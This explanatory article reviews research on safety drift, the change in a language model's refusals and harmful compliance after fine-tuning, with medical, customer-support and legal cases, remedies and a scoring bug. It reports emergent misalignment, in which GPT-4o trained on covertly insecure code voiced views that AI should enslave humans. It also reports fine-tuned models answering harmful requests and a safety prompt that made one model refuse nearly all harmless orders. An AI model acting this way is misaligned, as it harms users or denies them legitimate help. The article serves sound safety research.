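In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues were the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with harmful requests more often. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its paid service, and Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had released for download. Commonly used harmless training sets lowered safety "to some extent", and a developer who used one would have had no reason to look for the damage. Qi and colleagues summarised the work in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

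Many developers would soon be in that position. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all allowed customers to fine-tune models or had announced plans to. The brief also describes an argument made in the debate over the EU's AI law: a model should not count as high-risk if its provider has given it guardrails against dangerous instructions. That argument assumes the guardrails will still work after customers modify the model.

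Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can cause a loss of safety. They tested only two starting models, so they could not establish how often this happens or whether it affects the medical and legal models that people use.

### What it means for safety results to carry over

For a safety benchmark b, let h_b be a model's harmful-compliance rate. The safety drift on that benchmark is

d_b = h_b(fine-tuned model) − h_b(starting model)

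A positive d_b means that the fine-tuned model is less safe. Anyone who relies on the starting model's results assumes that d_b is close to zero on every benchmark that matters in the new setting. A more cautious developer might assume only that d_b has the same sign on all of them. One quick test would then show whether the model had become more or less safe, and the developer could skip the others.

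Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, found evidence against both assumptions. Their 100 models included fine-tuned models widely used in medicine and law, as well as controlled adaptations of open models, which they tested alongside the originals. The widely used models show what happens in practice, but their makers may have changed several things at once, so it is easier to attribute a change in behaviour to fine-tuning in the controlled adaptations.

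Khan and colleagues used both general and domain-specific safety benchmarks. Harmless fine-tuning produced large changes in measured safety that varied by model. Models often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. They conclude that developers need to retest models after fine-tuning, in conditions close to their intended use. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, published an accompanying brief called *Out of Tune*.

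Benchmarks would sometimes disagree even if fine-tuning had no effect on safety. Suppose a benchmark has 200 requests and two equally safe models each tend to answer about 30% of such requests. Chance alone can make their measured rates differ by up to about nine percentage points in either direction. On two such benchmarks, the differences would have opposite signs about half the time. Mixed results are therefore informative only when the changes are larger than chance would produce. Some published medical models have changed by far more than that.

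### One family of models with opposite results

For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as poisoning and overdose. About 40% were phrased as professional or forensic queries. A response was safe if it refused, urged caution or directed the person to proper help. A language model judged the answers and marked one unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even if hedged. On a sample of 200 questions, it agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time.

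The table shows four fine-tuned models alongside the safety-trained models that their makers started from.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Type of training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | General chat | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical | 1.6% | 4.8% |
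| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | General chat | 20.7% | 26.9% |

All four became less safe, but by very different amounts. Two teams gave the same Llama model medical training, and the rate of unsafe answers rose by about three percentage points in one case and sixty in the other. Knowing that a model has had medical training is therefore little help in predicting how much its safety has changed. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each team trained its model, and say that UltraMedical's training on medical material had no explicit safety constraints. UltraMedical also gave concrete harmful guidance, specific enough to act on, in 47.5% of its responses, compared with 1.5% for the starting model.

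The Qwen model's rise of 6.2 points means about 68 more unsafe answers out of 1,100. This is more than sampling error would explain, and it came from training on general conversation, with no medical specialisation.

UltraMedical looks much better in a different test. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient the medication labelled for another. A language model checked whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The UltraMedical models broke the principles less often than the general models they were built on, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

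Judging by the first test alone, UltraMedical's training badly damaged its safety, but the second test alone would suggest that the training helped. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different behaviour. The first test consists of requests for dangerous information in ordinary text. In the second, the model receives orders and must reply with robot commands in a fixed format. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to such structured output.

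The starting scores also help explain the contradiction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the medical questions, so fine-tuning could raise that rate far more than lower it. In the robot test, all 17 Llama models, apparently including the medical versions, broke the principles in more than 60% of their responses, which left much more room for improvement. Even the improved UltraMedical models were far from safe enough to control a robot around patients.

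The gap between 1.6% and more than 60% also shows that the published safety results may be incomplete before anyone fine-tunes the model. A hospital that saw only the first figure could reasonably think Llama was very cautious. It would need to test the model as a robot controller even if it planned no further training.

### Choosing the model to compare with

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can also depend on which starting model researchers compare it with. Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, another medical model, gave unsafe answers to 23.9% of Li and colleagues' questions. Its makers started from Meta's pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1, which gave unsafe answers to 59.7%. By that comparison, the medical training made the model much safer.

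Meta's own safety-trained version of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a rate of 1.6%. Aloe is about 22 points less safe than that version. The robot study compared each medical model with a general-purpose counterpart, and the Aloe models did worse there too.

Li and colleagues present Aloe as the exception in which fine-tuning improved safety, and they credit the safety examples that its makers included in the medical training. That conclusion about the training method is fair, because the makers started with an unsafe model and made it safer. But a clinic choosing between Aloe and Meta's own chat model needs to know how those two compare. A claim that a model is "safer than its base" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the exact version of the base model.

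### Medical models compared in pairs

The robot study included 14 medical models, each paired with a general counterpart. Seven were safer than their counterparts. On average, the 14 medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower.

Nakao and Takemoto checked this average with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 14 differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. The p-value was 0.451, meaning that if medical fine-tuning had no consistent effect, an imbalance at least this large would appear by chance about 45% of the time. The study therefore gives no good reason to expect medical training to make a model safer.

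Medical training could still affect safety, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. The version of Google's MedGemma with 4 billion weights was less safe than its general counterpart, but the one with 27 billion was safer.

Fourteen pairs are also too few to establish how often medical training reduces safety. Even if they were a random sample, seven out of 14 would be compatible with a true share from 23% to 77%. They are less informative than a random sample because they come from only six families of medical models, and models from the same family probably had similar training.

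*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, gave a more consistent result. It scores models from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest. Two II-Medical models both scored lower than the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. After medical training, the smaller model's score fell 1.10 points, from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger model's fell 1.55 points, from 6.40 to 4.85.

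This is good evidence that II-Medical's training weakened safety on this test, since each medical model was compared with a close match in size and origin. But both medical models came from the same developer, so they are closer to one example than two. The larger one lost more safety, whereas in the robot study only the larger MedGemma improved. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger starting model will prevent the problem.

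Most of the fine-tuned models in these comparisons are fairly small and are based on models released in 2024 or 2025. In the robot study, newer and larger open models tended to be safer, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best models available now. Old open models still matter in medicine, however, because privacy rules often make it difficult for a hospital to send patient records to an outside company, and a hospital can run an open model on its own machines.

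### Is a loss of safety more likely than a gain?

Evidence from refusal tests suggests that drift tends to reduce safety, in contrast to the even split in the robot study. *SafeTune* (2026) introduces software for measuring and repairing safety drift, and its experiments included 16 models, each fine-tuned with LoRA for a single pass over harmless data. Fifteen of the 16 scored lower than their starting models on a combined measure from seven refusal benchmarks. If gains and losses were equally likely and the models were independent, 15 or more would score lower about once in 4,000 attempts.

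*SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a reusable adapter for restoring safety, also found that models became less safe after fine-tuning, though the average change was smaller. Across five model families and four ordinary tasks, the average harmful-compliance rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. The fine-tuned models were about 90% accurate on their tasks, so a developer who checked only task performance could easily have missed the change.

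These results are compatible with those of the robot study, because the two studies differed in both training and the behaviour they measured. The *SafeTune* experiments used a short, standard form of training and measured refusals. The medical models in the robot study came from teams with their own training methods, and the test measured a different kind of behaviour. A developer who trains only on ordinary domain examples should therefore expect refusals to weaken, probably because nothing in the training rewards the model for keeping them. The size of the loss is much harder to predict. In *SafeTune*, it depended on both the model and the domain, and the largest drop was 64.5 percentage points.

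Fine-tuning can also change other kinds of behaviour. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which tests ways of choosing training data to limit side effects, covers four combinations of training data and behaviour outside the target task. Fine-tuning made that behaviour worse in three and better in the fourth. In one case, training on programming examples improved the model's Python but increased its bias on a test of stereotypes. In another, training raised scores on medical exam questions but lowered them on a test of truthfulness. Testing the models only with harmful requests would have missed both problems.

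These results are too mixed to support the claim that fine-tuning makes models unsafe. The less affected medical version of Llama gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of Li and colleagues' questions, while Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning did so for 20.7%. A buyer who rejected every fine-tuned model could therefore end up with a less safe one. But the evidence is easily strong enough to show that developers can't assume a starting model's results still apply after fine-tuning, and need to test the new model to find out how much it has changed.

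*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template for a "safety card" to accompany a model. The template limits the card's safety claims to one specific release and includes a warning that they "do not automatically transfer" to models that others derive from it. Under the template, anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card with new test results. This would help buyers notice when results are out of date, though someone would still have to run the new tests.

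### Can filters or repairs replace a new test?

Drift may matter less if a separate filter blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter's weights. Li and colleagues tried this with Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small model that classifies incoming questions as safe or unsafe. With the filter in place, the rate of unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, fell from 61.8% to 0.1%.

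That is a very large reduction, and a hospital using such a model should want a filter. But the filter also blocked roughly 7% of ordinary medical exam questions. Its standard refusals gave no useful guidance, which could be a serious drawback when someone asking about an overdose needs urgent help. The choice of filter mattered too, since OpenAI's moderation service caught only 46% of the dangerous questions. A filter for harmful requests also won't help if the model's answers to ordinary questions have become more biased or less truthful.

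Developers can also try to repair the model itself. The adapter in *SafeGene* lowered the average harmful-compliance rate from 39.91% to 28.44%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning, with almost no change in task accuracy. Specialisation therefore need not make models less safe, although at a rate of 28% they still answer many harmful requests.

A written reminder to behave responsibly did much less. When Nakao and Takemoto added one to the prompts of the 17 models that had broken the principles most often, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also raised the share of harmless orders that the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma refused from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would make the robot useless. A developer who tested only harmful orders after adding the reminder could have missed this.

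### How many questions a new test needs

The new test should ask the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same questions. Otherwise, a developer who sees a 20% rate of unsafe answers can't tell whether fine-tuning caused it. If the tool will issue commands or fill in forms, the test should require the same kind of output.

The number of questions a developer needs depends on how small a change they need to detect. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a rise like Qwen's, from 20.7% to 26.9%, takes about 740 questions per model, or 1,480 answers to judge in total. Somewhat fewer are needed when both models answer the same questions.

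Large changes in safety are much easier to find than small ones. On 20 questions drawn at random from Li and colleagues' set, UltraMedical would give about 12 unsafe answers on average, and the Llama model it was fine-tuned from would usually give none. An expert could read all 40 answers in an afternoon.

A sample of twenty questions would be too small to clear a model for use, because failures can be concentrated in a few subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave about 18 unsafe answers to the set of 1,100 questions, and 13 of them were in one of the ten categories, on anaesthesia and illegal organ removal. A random sample of twenty would contain only two questions from that category on average. Before release, the developer would need a larger set with enough questions on each of the most dangerous subjects in its field.

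## A customer-support assistant: why harmless training data can weaken refusals

The comparison of 100 models showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, but it was not designed to explain why. Customer support is a useful case for examining the causes. A travel company can train a support assistant on thousands of harmless conversations in which its staff changed bookings and explained refunds.

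Choudhari and Singh (2026) trained open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real booking-support exchanges. They prepared the exchanges in three versions, varying the personal data and the roles of customer and agent. The models strongly refused an average of 42.6% of harmful requests before training, and less often afterwards.

The starting figure shows that these models were not especially cautious to begin with. It counts only strong refusals, so a drop does not mean an equal rise in harmful answers, because some of the other replies may be weak refusals or fail to address the request.

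The size of the loss depends heavily on the training data. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the SafeTune results by starting model and kind of harmless training data. The table shows the average refusal rate on seven tests before training, then the change in percentage points after training on each kind of data.

| Starting model | Refusals before | Maths | Programming | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
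|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Every model lost at least 26 points after training on general instructions (everyday requests with helpful answers), and none lost more than six after training on maths. Booking conversations are probably closer to general instructions than to maths, so a travel company should expect a sizeable drop. But the programming column shows that such guesses are unreliable, since Qwen lost almost nothing after training on the same kind of data that lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 64.5 points.

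Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can operate at once.

### Nothing in the training protects refusals

Fine-tuning trains a model only to match the replies in its training set, so a model trained on booking conversations can stop refusing harmful requests without its training loss going up. Refusals depend on the same weights as explanations of refund rules, so an adjustment that improves the explanations can weaken the refusals.

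The same thing happens to other abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned Galician, a language of north-western Spain. After standard fine-tuning, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by 25.1 percentage points, and its average score on four general tests fell by 14.3 points. Researchers call this forgetting, although the model may still have the ability in some form and use it less.

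Forgetting does not fully explain why training can weaken refusals much more than knowledge. When Seth and colleagues trained a model on medical consultations, its refusal rate on one test fell by 29.5 points, while its score on medical exam questions fell by only about two. The comparison is a little unfair, because medical training should help preserve medical knowledge. But the lack of a penalty for losing refusals explains only why they can disappear, not what causes the loss.

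### The first few words of a reply

Refusals often begin with a set phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has written this phrase will probably go on to refuse, while one that has written "Of course, I'd be happy to help" will probably go on to help. The first few tokens therefore do much to determine whether the model refuses.

Support staff offer help at the start of almost every reply, so 5,000 training exchanges contain thousands of nearly identical openings. The effects of these openings on the model's weights add up, while the effects of the rest of each reply, which varies from customer to customer, may partly cancel out. The model can then learn to begin every reply by offering help, including its replies to harmful requests.

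*No, Of Course I Can!* offers some evidence for this explanation. It found that many deliberate attempts to make models unsafe with harmless data worked by removing refusals from the first few tokens. These attempts failed when a safety-trained model wrote those tokens and the fine-tuned model wrote the rest.

This is only indirect evidence about ordinary support data, which nobody has chosen for its effect on refusals. The explanation fits the small losses from maths, where answers usually begin with a calculation instead of an offer of help, but it fits the programming results less well. Qwen and the smaller Llama model trained on the same kind of examples, so the openings alone cannot explain a 64-point gap between them.

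### How a safe-looking update can go wrong

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the damage. It treats each weight as a coordinate, so the model is a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Training moves that point. Most directions of movement hardly affect the model's safe behaviour, but a few affect it a great deal.

A matrix called the Fisher information, F, records how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction. If training changes the weights by Δθ, the loss of safe behaviour is roughly

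loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Suppose F is 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the first direction gives ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5. The same move in the second gives 0.000005. A developer could therefore safely make large changes to a model if they avoided the sensitive directions.

In a space with so many dimensions, a random update would almost always miss the few sensitive directions. Some methods for safer fine-tuning also remove any part of the update that points into them. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, checking the direction only at the start gives false reassurance. Training follows the steepest downhill slope, which changes direction as the weights move, so a path that starts at right angles to a sensitive direction can bend towards it.

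The paper's main result is that this damage can grow with the fourth power of training time, t⁴. If a path starts out clear of the sensitive directions and bends towards them at a steady rate, the distance it travels into them grows with t², and the formula squares that distance. Doubling a very short training run would therefore multiply the damage by 16. The damage stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply, which could explain why some models seem stable for several training steps and then suddenly stop refusing.

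The proof depends on three conditions. The sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions, the first step must nearly avoid them, and the path must bend towards them. The experiments supported the first condition in small Qwen and Llama models. When training adjusted all the weights, the more harmful datasets also generally moved the model further in sensitive directions. But this measure of movement did not clearly predict harm for LoRA, which most small developers use. The researchers did not measure the bending because that took too much computation, so the fourth-power law is still a theoretical prediction.

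It also applies only to the start of training. In their original paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions. The share of highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through the data, and was 16.7% after three passes and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass and was 23.0% after five. Most of the increase came in the first pass, so stopping there would not have prevented it.

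The paper's claim that fine-tuning inevitably weakens safety is too strong. In its own results, one Llama model's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either maths problems or chat summaries. Gemma's refusal rate also did not change in Seth and colleagues' maths experiment.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety has directions of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined five open models and found that the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. This is compatible with the idea that training can bend towards sensitive directions, but it means that a developer may be unable to keep training out of them without also preventing the model from learning its job.

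Models built specifically for safety may be even more fragile. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that after Granite Guardian, a model that screens text for danger, was fine-tuned on harmless data, its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% and all its outputs became ambiguous. The paper proposes that a specialised model concentrates its safety behaviour in a small part of its internal representations, which is efficient but makes that behaviour easy to disrupt. A travel company that uses such a filter should therefore be very reluctant to fine-tune it on the company's own conversations.

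### When the training data are wrong

Faulty training data can do much more damage than the harmless, correct data discussed so far, and the effects can go beyond refusals. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

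The model expressed hostile views, such as that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions. The original GPT-4o did not do this. Among the models in the study, the rate was as high as 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such views.

In one of their control experiments, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Training on these examples did not have the same effect, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is supposed to help.

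These rates do not predict how often an ordinary support assistant would behave this way. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem, and every example in the main training set contained the same kind of fault. The results also varied widely between models. But a test with only harmful requests could miss the problem, because the model trained on insecure code still refused such requests far more often than a model trained to comply with them.

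Bad advice in other fields can be harmful too. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* compares several datasets using the same score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. These are the results when training adjusted all the weights.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
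| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training Llama on bad advice did nearly as much damage as training it on openly harmful examples, while training it on maths did very little. For Qwen, however, a hundred correct maths problems did almost as much damage as bad medical advice. Checking that the training data are correct is therefore important, but it does not guarantee a safe result.

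Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found a much smaller effect from ordinary domain data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 500 to 1,100 examples from law, cybersecurity or engineering, then tested it with three automated methods for getting around refusals. The average harmful-compliance rate rose from 18.8% to between 20.0% and 21.7%, compared with between 42.5% and 61.7% after training on openly harmful data.

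The increases from domain data may be due to chance. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests for each of the three methods, or 240 in total. If that was the sample size, the legal model gave about seven more harmful answers than the original, a difference that could easily arise between two equally safe models. The ordinary domain data also produced little sign of emergent misalignment. Pandey and colleagues used small datasets and stopped training early, so longer training might have had larger effects.

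Most support archives lie between these cases, with many correct replies and some wrong ones from staff who misremembered a refund rule. None of these experiments shows how many honest mistakes a dataset can contain before they affect a model's wider behaviour. Removing wrong replies is worthwhile in any case, because a model trained on them will repeat the errors to customers.

### Smaller training steps

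The easiest remedy to try is a lower learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training Llama-2-Chat on the Alpaca data at a rate of 0.00002 produced highly harmful answers to 15.8–23.6% of requests, depending on how many examples the model processed in each step. At 0.00005, the range was 31.5–46.4%. A developer would normally choose between these rates based on speed and accuracy, and could roughly double the share of highly harmful answers without noticing.

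Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, recommend trying a small learning rate first when adapting a model to a domain. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the loss of general abilities while keeping performance on the new task comparable. They also proposed TALR, which changes how much each token counts in training. It balanced general abilities and new-task performance better than the alternatives they tried, but no method removed the trade-off completely. They measured abilities such as general knowledge, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

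The Galician experiment shows that a small rate can have drawbacks. A judge compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original's, so a score of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Training method | Score against the original model | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | −14.3 points |
| Small learning rate | 77.5% | −0.7 points |
| TALR | 77.5% | −0.9 points |
| LoRA | 90.5% | −13.4 points |
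| FINCH | 90.0% | −2.4 points |

The small learning rate prevented nearly all the forgetting but lost about 30% of the improvement in Galician. Here TALR did no better than a small rate alone. LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights, caused almost as much forgetting as standard training. FINCH, the method the paper introduces, adjusts the learning rate according to the model's current error. It kept the full improvement with much less forgetting, but this result comes from one experiment by the method's developers.

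A lower learning rate doesn't always help, so developers should not assume that the lowest one is the safest. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) briefly trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning problems at two learning rates. At the higher rate, its score on following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At a rate five times lower, it fell to 40.5%, and a second pass through the data hardly improved it. The model had only been pretrained, so the result may not apply to a safety-trained one.

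The starting model also matters. In *DataRx* (2026), a Mistral model with weak initial safety lost a substantial part of it even at the conservative learning rate of 0.00002. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so developers have a reason to choose them. A sensible approach is to train at several rates and measure both task accuracy and refusals at each.

### Changing the training data

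If refusals weaken because nothing in the training rewards them, the developer can mix harmful requests, paired with good refusals, into the support conversations. These examples also break the pattern in which every reply opens with an offer of help. Li and colleagues credited this kind of mixing with improving the safety of the Aloe medical model.

The developer needs to choose the added examples carefully. A travel company's assistant should refuse to reveal another guest's room number, but it should still help a parent who has lost a child's booking. The model may not learn to tell such requests apart if the set contains only refusals of extreme requests. Too many refusals may make it turn away ordinary customers, so the developer also needs to test it with harmless questions that sound alarming.

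Many companies want their support assistants to sound warm, but training a model to sound warm can also make it easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. This effect is weaker when the training data include calm, friendly replies to difficult users. This suggests that a developer can keep the friendly tone if the examples also show how to stay friendly without giving in.

The company could also choose more carefully among the examples it already has. With *SAFE-DRIFT*, the developer supplies prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The software then picks the set of training examples expected to improve the target task most while keeping ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, the formula from the geometric theory, below a chosen limit. In tests that included programming and medical questions, this reduced the unwanted changes while keeping competitive performance on the task.

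The method protects only the behaviour the developer specifies. A company that supplies only prompts about violence gets no assurance about privacy. The formula is also an approximation for small changes to the weights, so it becomes less reliable as training continues.

A developer can also add a term to the training objective that penalises the loss of safety. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with legal data. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's refusal rate from 80.3% to 51.9%, whereas the best protected version reached 93.6%. That version also scored 10.1 points higher on a law exam than the ordinary fine-tuned model. The result is impressive, but it came from a single run, and seven other methods of this type barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. A refusal rate above the starting model's may also include refusals of acceptable requests, which this average does not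 count separately. Some remedies have also failed in small models.

### Repairing the weights afterwards

These remedies all require control over training. A company that has bought or downloaded a fine-tuned model may have only the finished weights. Several methods try to restore the model's refusals by editing those weights directly, sometimes in seconds.

Seth and colleagues built a clinical assistant by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances. Its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, hardly changed.

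One repair, task arithmetic, starts from two versions of a model, one with extra safety training and one without. Subtracting the second version's weights from the first's gives an estimate of what the safety training changed. Task arithmetic then adds a fraction of that difference to the fine-tuned model's weights. RESTA also adds a safety correction to the weights. SafeMerge changes only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have disturbed safety.

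| Version of the model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic, one-fifth strength | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge gave the best overall result and took 4.3 seconds. On HarmBench, it recovered 14.5 of the 29.5 points that fine-tuning had removed. The repaired model still failed to refuse 28% of the requests, more than twice the original model's 13%. RESTA improved the HarmBench result slightly but made the model worse on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, and on the medical exam.

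In a separate run, the researchers applied task arithmetic at full strength. The refusal rate fell to 13.5%, far below that of the damaged model they were trying to fix. The medical score fell to 20.7%, below the 25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions. A correction calculated from one pair of models is only an estimate of the right correction for another model. A small amount can help, but a large amount can overwrite much of what makes the model work.

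The developer therefore has to tune the strength of the repair by trying several settings and measuring refusals and medical accuracy for each. The developer then has to test the chosen version on new questions, because the questions that guided the choice would make the repair look better than it is.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective repair called SPECTRA. The method compares the starting model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and uses the difference as a direction associated with refusal. It then edits the fine-tuned model's weights so that the model's activity moves in that direction mainly when a prompt resembles the harmful ones. The edit should have almost no effect on responses to ordinary questions.

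A simpler version of this edit, tried on a medical model based on Llama-2-Chat, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, but compliance in another test rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. Without the edit, the model had complied with none of 100 harmful requests under normal conditions, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen no need for a repair.

Researchers disagree about how effective such repairs can be. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach and colleagues (2026) found that their method reduced harmful responses while maintaining or improving the model's usefulness. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right that safe and useful behaviour share the same directions, repairs that target separate safety directions will have limited effect. The clinical results fit either view, since SafeMerge preserved medical accuracy but restored only about half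 of the lost refusals on HarmBench.

A repair can also pass general tests without fixing the problem that matters most in the domain. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant for credit decisions on 1,035 loan cases. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to test fair lending, the share of replies that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

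They repaired the weights and also adjusted the model's internal activity as it generated text. General refusals rose to 97.5%, higher than before fine-tuning, and the quality of the loan decisions improved, but the share of biased justifications fell only to 83.3%. A bank that looked only at the general refusal rate would have considered the repaired model safer than the original, although it was still more likely to discriminate.

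## A scoring error that looked like a loss of safety

Researchers measure how fine-tuning changes a model's safety by sorting thousands of replies into refusals and harmful answers, usually with software. In Paramkusham's experiments with small medical, legal and financial models, the software counted hundreds of refusals as harmful answers because of a punctuation mark. As a result, one legal model seemed to have lost most of its safety when it had hardly changed.

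The experiments covered every combination of three starting models, three domains, two kinds of training data (ordinary text and text with deliberate errors), four training methods and three random seeds, which fix random choices in training such as the order of the examples. The resulting 216 runs took about 16 weeks on one consumer graphics card. The safety test consisted of 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama answered nearly all of them even before fine-tuning, so only the other two models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, could become much less safe.

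### One character

The scoring program searched each reply for phrases that are typical of refusals. If it found none, it counted the reply as harmful. Suppose the list of phrases includes "I can't", and a model gives these two replies:

- I can't help with that request.
- I can’t help with that request.

The first reply contains the straight apostrophe found on keyboards, which is character 39 in Unicode, the standard numbering of text characters. The second contains the curled apostrophe used in printed books, character 8217. A program that compares characters finds "I can't" only in the first, so it counts the second as a harmful answer.

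The table shows harmful-compliance rates before and after Paramkusham corrected the scoring error. The models in the last two rows were trained only on a public set of replies that people had preferred, and this training was supposed to make them safer.

| Model | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, starting model | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary legal training | 70.2% | 10.2% |
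| Llama 3.2 1B, preferred replies only | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B, preferred replies only | 99.5% | 24.5% |

If h is the true harmful-compliance rate and m is the share of refusals that the program misses, the measured rate is h + m(1 − h). These figures imply that the program missed about 5% of the starting model's refusals and 67% of the legal model's. If it had missed 5% for both models, the comparison would have been nearly right. The legal model probably learned to write curled apostrophes from its training on legal documents, which often use them.

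About 85% of the legal model's "harmful" answers were refusals, so reading a few of them would have exposed the problem. The fix is to replace curled apostrophes with straight ones before searching. Developers have to do this explicitly because Unicode's standard normalisation forms don't change curled apostrophes. Paramkusham rescored the results, but the revised paper still contains a leftover second conclusion that reports the rise to 70% as a finding.

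### The corrected results

After ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, the harmful-compliance rate of the two safety-trained models rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise for any combination of model, domain and data was 10.3 points.

On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy built around common misconceptions, Gemma lost 10–13% of its starting score after medical or financial training, while Llama gained about two points after legal or financial training. Testing only Llama would not have revealed Gemma's losses.

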